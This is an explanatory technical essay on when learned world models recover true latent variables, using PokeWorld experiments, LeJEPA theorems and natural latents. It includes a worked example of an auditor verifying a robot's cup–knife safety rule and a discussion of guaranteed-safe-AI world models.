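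The errors also affected planning. The planner compared 210 candidate action sequences, each six steps long, and chose the one whose predicted end point was closest to a goal. When the training actions varied little, the chosen sequence could end far from where the model predicted, but this error almost disappeared with ample variation. These systems have the linear dynamics that the theorem assumes, though, and the observations are pairs of numbers instead of photographs.

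Nam and colleagues studied world models closer to those that robotics researchers use. They trained the models on expert demonstrations of four simulated tasks, then tested them on new goals that combined familiar states and actions in unfamiliar ways. In one training task, an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. A variant of this task requires the agent to go round the block to a corner, so it has to move in directions that the experts rarely chose from those positions.

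Some of the models received the true state instead of images, which removes any error in the representation. In the variants without contact, these models planned at least as well as on the original task. In the variants that required pushing or gripping, their prediction errors were often 10 to 1,000 times as large as on the original task. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the dynamics. When an agent moves freely, an action has roughly the same effect everywhere, so a model can learn it in one place and apply it in another, but when a finger touches a block, the effect depends on exactly where and how they meet.

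They also measured how much one model's internal representation changed when they replaced the recorded action with alternatives from a fixed set and kept the state the same. The representation changed less in the regions where the experts' behaviour was most constrained. We would expect this if the model partly predicted the experts' habits, although low sensitivity to actions does not by itself make a prediction wrong.

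The recordings may not need to cover all combinations. If the cup's next position depends only on its current position and the push, the recordings need to cover combinations of these two, but not every position of the knife as well. Nam and colleagues prove that a correctly learned mechanism of this kind carries over to new scenes as long as its inputs stay within the range of the training data. If the cup can hit the knife, the knife's position is also an input, so the recordings need to cover it too.

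### Actions that separate the latents

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues leaves a rotation undetermined, so one learned coordinate may still mix the cup and the knife. *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) uses actions to remove this mixture. In its model, the latents at each step are independent of one another given the previous state and the action. Different actions serve the same purpose as different days or regimes in the theorems on time series.

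For d latents, there must be 2d + 1 actions that change the transitions in sufficiently different ways, so the cup and the knife require five. As with TDRL, the condition fails if the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, so actions that only move the cup's expected position are not enough. The linear model of Zhang and colleagues has constant noise, which is consistent with its latents being recovered only up to a rotation.

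The theorem's objective rewards high entropy as well as accurate prediction, and in its stated form it reaches its lower bound only if the learned vector is uniformly distributed over a cube. As in the work with several cameras, this conflicts with separating latents that depend on one another at the same moment, such as the positions of a cup and a knife laid beside it.

In simulations that followed their model, Liu and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.857 with five distinct actions and 0.959 with fifty. Recovery was worse when the actions changed only the mean or only the variance. Here too, a high R² did not mean that a model had separated the variables. In one simulated control environment, a competing JEPA model had an R² of 0.989 for the state under a nonlinear regression, but an MCC of 0.485.

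### Properties that no single frame shows

These theorems assume that a frame shows the whole state. A cup's weight affects how it moves when pushed, but you can't see the weight in a single photograph. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PokeWorld, a simulated environment for studying such properties. A robot finger pushes an object whose mass, drag and stiffness change from episode to episode while its appearance stays the same.

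Each property has a different measurable effect. Drag determines how quickly a gliding object slows down, whatever its mass. Mass determines how much a given impact changes the object's velocity. Stiffness determines the height and duration of the force peak when the finger hits the object, but barely affects the object's motion.

Tan and colleagues first measured how much of this can be recovered from the recordings. They trained a separate network with labels to estimate each property from 16 steps of data that included contact. The network used the object's motion, the finger's motion and the touch readings, and it estimated stiffness with an R² of 0.78, mass with 0.71 and drag with 0.41. The R² for drag was 0.99 on stretches where the object glided freely.

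They then trained world models with different inputs and prediction targets. Every model predicted its own future representations, and some also predicted sensor readings. After training, the researchers fitted a linear regression from each model's internal state to each property.

| Inputs | Sensor readings it had to predict | R² for stiffness |
|---|---|---|
| Frames | None | −0.03 |
| Frames, finger motion, touch | None | −0.01 |
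| Frames | Finger motion | −0.01 |
| Frames | Touch | 0.43 |
| Frames | Finger motion, touch | 0.47 |
| Frames, finger motion, touch | Finger motion, touch | 0.50 |

Linear regression could not recover stiffness when touch was only an input, but it could when the model had to predict touch. Small neural networks scored almost the same on stiffness, so the linear regression was not simply missing information stored in a nonlinear form. When Tan and colleagues gave progressively less weight to the moments of contact in the touch prediction, the R² for stiffness fell from 0.49 to 0.31, then to 0.10, and to 0.00 when they left those moments out.

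The training loss explains this. With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome given the model's input, so encoding a property lowers the loss only if the property changes that average. Stiffness hardly changes where the object goes, so encoding it barely lowers the loss for a model that predicts only future frames.

The model that predicted touch from frames alone recovered stiffness with an R² of 0.43, although the labelled network had failed to recover it without the finger and touch readings (R² −0.03). So the labelled network's scores are not upper limits, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. The labelled network probably did worse because it received only the object's path in this test, while the frames also show the finger and how far it presses into the object.

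How far ahead a model predicts matters for similar reasons. An object's velocity has little effect on the next frame but a large effect on the frame 16 steps later. In one setting, a model that predicted only the next step gave an R² of 0.05 for position and 0.11 for velocity. Predicting 1, 4 and 16 steps ahead raised these to 0.90 and 0.35.

### Readable and used

Even if an engineer can read a property from a model's internal state, the model's forecasts may not depend on it. Tan and colleagues measured this dependence with a slope ratio, which divides how much a forecast changes with the property by how much the simulated outcome changes. The ratio is 1 if the forecast changes as much as the simulated outcome and 0 if it doesn't change with the property.

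The drag results show that a model can use a property that is hard to read from it. In the model that received and predicted everything, the R² for drag was only 0.12 on recordings with contact. It was higher on free glides, but still well below the labelled network's 0.99. Yet the model forecast shorter glides when drag was higher, almost exactly as it should, with a slope ratio of 1.04. When the forecast started at the moment the finger let go, however, the slope ratio was close to zero.

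For the opposite case, Tan and colleagues gave three models the object's position and velocity as extra inputs. The first was a baseline, the second also had training targets designed to make the three properties readable, and the third received the true values of those properties. The error in the table compares the predicted effect of a push with the simulated effect. It is 0 for a perfect prediction and 1 for a model that predicts no effect.

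| Measurement | Baseline | Extra targets | True values given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass, R² of the readout | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Mass, slope ratio for the effect of a push | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Mass, error in the effect of a push | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Drag, R² of the readout | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Drag, slope ratio after release | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| Stiffness, R² of the readout | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
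| Stiffness, slope ratio for peak force | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The extra targets made mass much easier to decode, but the forecasts responded to it only weakly and their error did not fall. On free glides, the same model represented drag almost perfectly but still predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Stiffness was the exception, because the model had to predict peak force.

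The form of the predictor can be part of the problem. In the original PokeWorld models, the part that forecasts 16 steps ahead adds a term computed from the actions to a term computed from the internal state. It therefore predicts the same effect for a push on a heavy object as on a light one, even if the internal state encodes their masses. This would be adequate for the linear system of Zhang and colleagues, where the effect of an action does not depend on the state. In PokeWorld, it violates their assumption that the predictor can represent the best possible prediction.

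The training objective also matters. Tan and colleagues froze the model with the extra targets and trained new forecasting parts on the same simulated pushes. When these parts were trained to predict future representations, the error in the effect of a push was 0.34. When they were trained to predict the effect itself (the difference between the outcomes with and without the push), the error fell to 0.19 and the slope ratio for mass rose from 0.18 to 0.60. But the baseline model, which barely represented mass, also reached an error of 0.19, with a slope ratio of only 0.06, so most of the gain in accuracy did not come from using the mass.

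This kind of training needs the outcomes of two different actions taken from exactly the same starting point. Like the counterfactual pairs of pictures, these outcomes are easy to get only in a simulator.

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison of inputs and prediction targets on recordings of a real robot arm with a camera and a wrist force sensor. On tasks not in the training data, the R² for the current force was 0.88 when the model received and predicted force, and −0.16 when it received force but predicted only its own representations. An untrained network with the same inputs scored 0.91, so training the model to predict only its own representations had removed force information that the untrained network kept.

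Unlike in the simulation, predicting force from images alone did not help, and the R² was −0.21. The real recordings have no labels for mass, drag or stiffness, so this test covers only force, which the robot's own sensor already measures.

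## What an auditor could conclude from an identifiability guarantee

Suppose a company wants to put a robot beside the table and hires an auditor to confirm from the robot's world model that the cup stays at least 10 cm from the knife. The cup slides on a rail along the front of the table and the knife on a second rail just behind it, and the auditor measures the gap along the rails. Their positions, c and k, are in centimetres from the middle, and each has a standard deviation of 20 cm. With z₁ = c/20 and z₂ = k/20, the rule becomes |z₁ − z₂| ≥ 0.5.

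To support its encoder, the company cites a theorem from *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026). LeJEPA trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two frames taken a moment apart, while keeping the overall distribution of vectors standard Gaussian. The theorem assumes that the latents z are independent standard Gaussians and that each one's next value is ρ times its current value plus Gaussian noise, with the same ρ for every latent. Under these assumptions, every encoder with the lowest possible loss gives ẑ = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection.

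To get from this theorem to the claim about the cup, the auditor needs five premises.

1. The world belongs to the class that the theorem covers.
2. The recordings vary in the way that the theorem requires.
3. The trained model is close to the optimum of its objective.
4. The remaining ambiguity does not affect whether the claim is true, or labelled frames remove it.
5. The latent that the theorem identifies is the quantity people mean.

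If any premise fails, the theorem no longer supports the claim, though the claim may still be true.

### Whether the world fits the theorem

The auditor can judge some assumptions by looking at the table. This example has two rails because objects on the same rail cannot overlap, so their positions would not be independent.

The shared ρ is a more fragile assumption. Suppose the correlation between paired frames is 0.98 for the cup's position and 0.90 for the knife's. For two uncorrelated outputs with unit variance, the training loss is 4 − 2(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the outputs' correlations between paired frames. The true positions give a loss of 0.24. But (z₁² − 1)/√2, a curved function of the cup's position, has a correlation of 0.98² = 0.96. An encoder that outputs this function instead of the knife's position has a lower loss, 0.12, but its representation contains no information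 about the knife. Klindt and colleagues saw this substitution in simulations. Taking the paired frames closer together does not help, because at half the interval the correlations are 0.99 and 0.95, and 0.99² is still above 0.95.

If training requires only that the outputs be uncorrelated with unit variance, this wrong encoder is the best one, and repeated training runs would agree on it up to a rotation. A scatter plot would expose the error, because the two outputs would lie on a parabola instead of forming a round cloud. (Forcing the outputs to be fully Gaussian rules out the parabola, but the theorem still gives no guarantee when the correlations differ.)

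Klindt and colleagues concede that observations alone cannot show whether real latents are Gaussian, but the theorem has a testable consequence. For an optimal encoder, the later frame's vector equals ρ times the earlier frame's vector, plus Gaussian noise of the same size in every direction. If the company's recordings fail this test, either the world is outside the class the theorem covers or training stopped too early. If they pass, and the encoder loses no information, some set of Gaussian latents explains the frames.

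Those latents could be logarithms of distance instead of positions in centimetres. If the logarithm of the cup's distance from the end of the rail follows the theorem's model, the encoder recovers that logarithm and passes the test. Equal steps in the learned coordinate then correspond to equal ratios of distance, which the auditor would notice only by measuring the distances.

A machine-checked proof does not help with this premise. Klindt and colleagues verified their proofs in Lean, a program that checks each logical step, but took some standard background results as given. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it cannot check whether a real cup satisfies them. The assumptions are also easy to misread. For example, the paper describes a latent that flips its sign whenever it is close to zero, before the usual shrinking and noise, like a cup that jumps to the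 mirror-image spot whenever it comes within 20 cm of the middle. This latent stays Gaussian and has additive noise, but the theorem does not cover it.

### Whether the recordings vary enough

The word "stays" makes this a claim about the future, so the auditor also needs to trust the model's predictions of what the robot's pushes will do. Zhang and colleagues' theorem for models with actions requires the pushes to vary even when the state is the same. The auditor can estimate this variation without knowing the latents. If the camera's map is invertible, knowing the frame is equivalent to knowing the state, so she can train a network to predict the push from the frame and measure the variance it fails to explain. A weak network would leave too much variance unexplained, and she would overestimate how much the pushes vary.

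Making the premise true during recording is safer. If the robot adds its own random noise to every push, the variance of the push given the state is at least the variance of that noise. The same theorem also requires a positive spectral margin, which depends on the hidden state's dynamics. The auditor could calculate this margin from the trained model, but the result would be reliable only if the model had already recovered the state.

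### Whether training came close to the optimum

The theorem of Klindt and colleagues has an approximate version for encoders that fall short of the optimum. If the outputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, the average squared error E‖ẑ − Qz‖² is at most D + D², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)) and δ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. This minimum is 2(1 − ρ)N for N latents, so both δ and D depend on ρ, a property of the hidden world.

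Suppose the company reports a loss of 0.4 for its two latents. If ρ is 0.9, the minimum is 0.4 and recovery is perfect. If ρ is 0.95, the minimum is 0.2, so D is about 2.1 and the bound on the error is about 6.5. That bound guarantees nothing, because an encoder whose outputs were unrelated to the positions would have an error of 4.

The loss sets a lower limit on ρ, because no encoder's outputs can be more strongly correlated on average than the latents. Here ρ must be at least 1 − 0.4/4 = 0.9. The auditor can only look for an upper limit by searching for better encoders. If a larger network reaches a loss of 0.3, she knows that the company's model was not optimal. If no network does better, the model may be optimal, or all the networks may have fallen short of the optimum in the same way.

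In the experiments of Klindt and colleagues, lower training loss was associated with better recovery, so they recommend the loss as an indicator. But the loss is a useful indicator only where the theorem's assumptions hold. For a simulated two-jointed arm, R² reached 0.95 when the joint angles followed the Gaussian process the theorem assumes, but it never rose above 0.5 when the recordings came from an arm carrying out a task.

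### What each ambiguity does to the 10 cm rule

Now suppose that the first three premises hold, and consider which claims survive each kind of ambiguity.

Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner that minimises the distance to a goal picks the same actions in the learned coordinates as in the true ones, because a rotation or reflection preserves distances between whole scenes. The robot could therefore restore the table to the state in a photograph without any labels. But applying the 10 cm rule to the learned coordinates can give the wrong answer. If Q is a 45-degree rotation, ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ equals −√2z₂, so an engineer who checks that |ẑ₁ − ẑ₂| is at least 0.5 is checking that the knife is at least 7 cm from the middle of its rail. If the cup and the knife are both 20 cm to the right, the check passes even though the true gap is zero.

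As in the first section's linear example, labelled frames give the weights in c − k = u₁ẑ₁ + … + u_dẑ_d. Since there are d weights, d frames with a measured gap can be enough. Suppose the frame with the cup at 20 and the knife at 0 has the vector (0.71, 0.71), and the frame with these positions swapped has (−0.71, 0.71). The equations 0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ = 20 and −0.71u₁ + 0.71u₂ = −20 give u₁ = 28.2 and u₂ = 0. If the latents also include the lamp's brightness, it must vary between the labelled frames too. Otherwise one weight is undetermined, and the computed gap could change with the brightness.

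An arbitrary matrix plus a shift needs only one more frame, for a total of d + 1. This agrees with a table in the position paper by Joshi and colleagues, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, which lists the weakest guarantee each task needs. For yes-or-no classification, that is recovery up to a matrix and a shift, because these keep a straight boundary straight. Joshi and colleagues also call element-wise recovery the strongest guarantee and say it includes all the others. As the first section showed, that is wrong if the coordinates are warped.

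If each learned coordinate is an object's position, rescaled and shifted, and the auditor knows which coordinate is the cup's, she can work out its scale and offset from two frames with known cup positions. For example, if the coordinate ẑ is 0.3 with the cup at −10 cm and 1.1 with the cup at 14 cm, then the cup's position in centimetres is c = 30ẑ − 19. The two positions should be far apart. If each measurement can be wrong by 1 cm, the scale can be off by 8% when the positions are 24 cm apart, and by 100% when they are 2 cm apart. If the auditor doesn't know which coordinate belongs to which object, she needs a third frame, because either assignment can fit two frames exactly.

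Component-wise recovery can warp each coordinate, but a continuous invertible function of one position always increases or always decreases, so the order of positions along the rail survives, possibly reversed. For a rule about one object, such as "the cup stays left of the 30 cm mark", one frame with the cup at the mark gives the threshold, and a second shows which side of it is left. For the gap between the cup and the knife, the auditor can calibrate both coordinates by photographing the two objects at every 5 cm of a one-metre rail, which takes 21 frames. If a new reading puts the cup between 40 and 45 cm, she accepts the arrangement when the knife's reading is at or beyond its reading for 55 cm. The gap is then at least 10 cm, however warped the coordinates are, and false alarms occur only when the gap is below 15 cm.

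If the cup and the knife form a block, their positions can be mixed in any invertible way, and the auditor has to learn a map from the block to the gap. Marking positions every 5 cm now takes 21² = 441 frames, or almost 200,000 if both objects can also move forwards and backwards. Even then, the auditor can't be certain of anything between the marks, because a reading there no longer has to lie between the readings at neighbouring marks.

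| Ambiguity left | Claims that survive without labels | Labelled frames for the 10 cm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order, scale and offset | One movement of the cup was twice as long as another | 3 |
| Rotation or reflection of d latents | The scene is closer to one reference frame than to another | About d |
| Matrix and shift of d latents | One scene is halfway between two others | d + 1 |
| Warping of each coordinate | The cup is between two places where it stood before | 21 (marks every 5 cm) |
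| Mixing within the block | The cup or the knife has moved, whatever the lamp does | Hundreds, with no certainty between them |

### Whether the latent is what people mean

People who ask for a 10 cm gap probably mean the space between the cup's side and the blade. If c is the centre of a cup 8 cm wide, the side is 4 cm closer to the knife, so a 10 cm gap between the learned positions leaves only 6 cm between the side and the blade. Both gaps are functions of the same latents, so no theorem about frames can settle which one the rule refers to. The auditor has to ask the rule's writers and then label frames to match their answer.

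She can then test all the premises together on labelled frames she did not use for fitting. If the predicted gap is wrong on a new frame, at least one premise is false or the fitting labels were inaccurate.

Joshi and colleagues also warn about how to word the result, ranking claims on three levels: associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. "The gap can be read from the vector" is an association. "Changing this reading changes the robot's plan" needs an experiment that alters the vector. "The robot would have stopped on Tuesday if the reading had been right" also needs a model of everything else that happened on Tuesday. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of AI models, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. An auditor who writes that the model "knows" the gap would also be overstating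 the evidence.

### The case for and against relying on the theorem

Joshi and colleagues give the strongest argument for identifiability. Many methods for reading a model's internal variables work in the test and then fail when conditions change. With a theorem, people know which assumption to verify and what failure to expect if it doesn't hold, so they can rule out some failures before deployment. Their example is a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts. If sentiment and topic always change together in the data, the method recovers a mixture of the two, and a developer can predict this without training anything. Similarly, the auditor knows to look for the parabola only because the theorem shows that a shared ρ matters. Dalrymple and colleagues defend explicit world models in much the same way. They argue that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world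 that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

The opposing argument is that an auditor cannot verify the theorem's premises without labels, and doesn't need the theorem if she has plenty of them. With enough labelled frames, she can train a network to predict the gap and test it on 3,000 new frames. If it makes no mistakes, she can be 95% confident that its error rate on similar frames is below 0.1%. Without labels, she cannot check whether the latents are positions, whether ρ is shared, or whether training reached the optimum. In the light tunnel tests, all three methods failed on real photographs even though the researchers had built the data to fit each method's assumptions about the latents.

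Joshi and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a method should be judged by its success on well-chosen test tasks. They reply that success is informative only if it rules out other internal explanations that would pass the test but fail at the real goal. This is a fair criticism of tests, but it also applies to the theorem's premises. For example, the recordings in which the encoder finds the logarithm of the cup's distance pass every check that needs no labels.

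I think the opposing argument is right about proof but understates how useful the theorem is when an auditor has some labels, though not thousands. With 21 labelled frames, she can check the gap everywhere on the rails if recovery is component-wise, but not if the cup and the knife form a block. The result still depends on the premises, so she should use some labels to test them, particularly in places and lighting that the fitting frames did not cover. For a concept such as "harm", however, people may disagree about the labels. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that research on the insides of AI models lacks true concept labels, and they ask instead what a representation lets people do.

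### Naming the concepts in advance

One alternative is to decide what the latents mean before training. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani et al., 2026) does this with Concept-Grounded World Models. The encoder outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each named concept, such as "the agent is in this cell of the grid". The predictor has no trained parameters and applies transition rules that people wrote in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. Individual frames are unlabeled, but each recorded episode has a few yes-or-no labels, such as whether the agent ever reached the goal. The encoder is trained to output concept values that agree with the labels and the rules.

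In two simulated grid games, the encoder recognised the concepts almost perfectly, even with only 50 training episodes in most settings. It was compared with LeWorldModel, a JEPA world model, using a linear regression trained on labels to read out LeWorldModel's concepts. LeWorldModel did just as well on single frames but got worse when predicting further ahead, while the concept model's written rules stayed exact. In a variant where a door opened and closed at every step, the concept model reached the goal in 94.9% of tests and LeWorldModel in 7.2%. Neither was retrained, but the concept model was given the new door's rules and LeWorldModel got no equivalent information.

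This would give the auditor concepts like "the cup is in cell 7", so they wouldn't need to search for the cup's coordinate and could read the 10 cm rule directly. But the encoder could still attach a concept's name to the wrong object. If the only labels say whether the rule was broken during an episode, and the written rules treat the cup and the knife alike, then an encoder that swaps the two fits the labels as well as a correct one. The swap doesn't affect the gap between them, but it is a serious problem for a rule about the knife alone. Andreoni and colleagues warn that incomplete rules can allow such shortcuts.

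Training can also fail. In the games Andreoni and colleagues used, one rule is that if the agent tries to move right and stays where it is, there must be a wall to its right. An encoder can satisfy this rule by giving the agent no position, and the concepts were much less accurate unless training prevented this. The method also assumes that the environment is deterministic, that each frame shows every concept, and that people know all the rules, and a kitchen table meets none of these conditions.

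### Translating between models without a true latent

Another approach does not assume a true latent. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations but may explain them with different latents. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's. In the audit, Alice is the auditor, Bob is the network, and the observations could be simultaneous frames from a left and a right camera.

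A latent is a mediator if the two observations are independent once we know it, and it is redundant if either observation alone determines it. The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent, because any information that both observations reveal must be in the mediator. If both cameras see the cup and the knife, the gap is redundant. So if the network's vector is a mediator between the cameras, the gap must be a function of the vector. The theorem doesn't require Gaussian latents, ρ, or any assumption about how the network was trained.

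A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is an approximate example, since we can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and distant portions are nearly independent once we know it. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's latent is a mediator, she has a guarantee that holds for every mediator Bob might use if and only if her latent is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either the left frame or the right frame as his latent, so each frame alone must determine Alice's.

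The theorem shows that the vector contains the gap but not how to read it, so the auditor still needs as many labels as for a block. She also has to check that the vector is a mediator. If daylight affects both frames and the vector leaves it out, the frames remain dependent given the vector, so it is not a mediator. She could test for this by training a network to predict the right frame from the vector and checking whether adding the left frame as an input improves the prediction. As with the pushes, a vector that fails the condition could pass this test if the network is too weak.

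The result also holds approximately, which matters because real cameras never agree perfectly. In a worked example, somebody flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first, and the theorem implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits. For the auditor's yes-or-no question, 0.12 bits would be a lot. The vector might determine the answer in 88% of frames and leave both answers equally likely in the rest, so the best possible reading would be wrong 6% of the time.

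### What a safety guarantee asks of a world model

In the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model must predict the effects of the AI's outputs and describe the world in enough detail to express the safety specification. It should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. It must also represent the conditions under which it applies and its own uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can assign probabilities to. People should be able to audit the relevant parts or monitor them while the system runs.

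"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from level 0, no model at all, to level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, and level 3 requires causal models that human experts have fully audited. An identified encoder with a neural predictor would be close to level 1, because the predictor is still a black box. The identifiability theorem helps more with the specification, which has its own scale from 0 to 7. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula in which neural networks link human concepts to physical states. "The gap is at least 10 cm" is such a formula, and the encoder with its labelled frames provides the link.

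The theorem covers only frames from the training distribution, and a monitor that raises an alarm whenever a vector falls outside the range of the labelled frames can miss frames from outside that distribution. For example, if somebody puts down a second knife and the encoder does not respond to it, the vector does not change and the monitor raises no alarm.

Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for model error. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 37% after 1,000 steps. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001.

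This limits how much error the encoder can make. If the robot keeps a gap of 15 cm in the model, the rule fails only if the encoder misjudges the gap by more than 5 cm, or 0.25 units. If the encoder's average squared error is E, the gap's is at most 2E, so the share of frames with such a misjudgment is at most 2E/0.25² = 32E. E must therefore be below about 0.0000003. By the bound of Klindt and colleagues, with ρ = 0.9, the loss can then exceed its minimum of 0.4 by at most 0.00000006. This limit is pessimistic because it allows for the worst possible spread of errors, but it ignores mistakes in predicting the pushes. The auditor also does not know ρ, so she cannot tell whether the minimum is 0.4 or 0.2.
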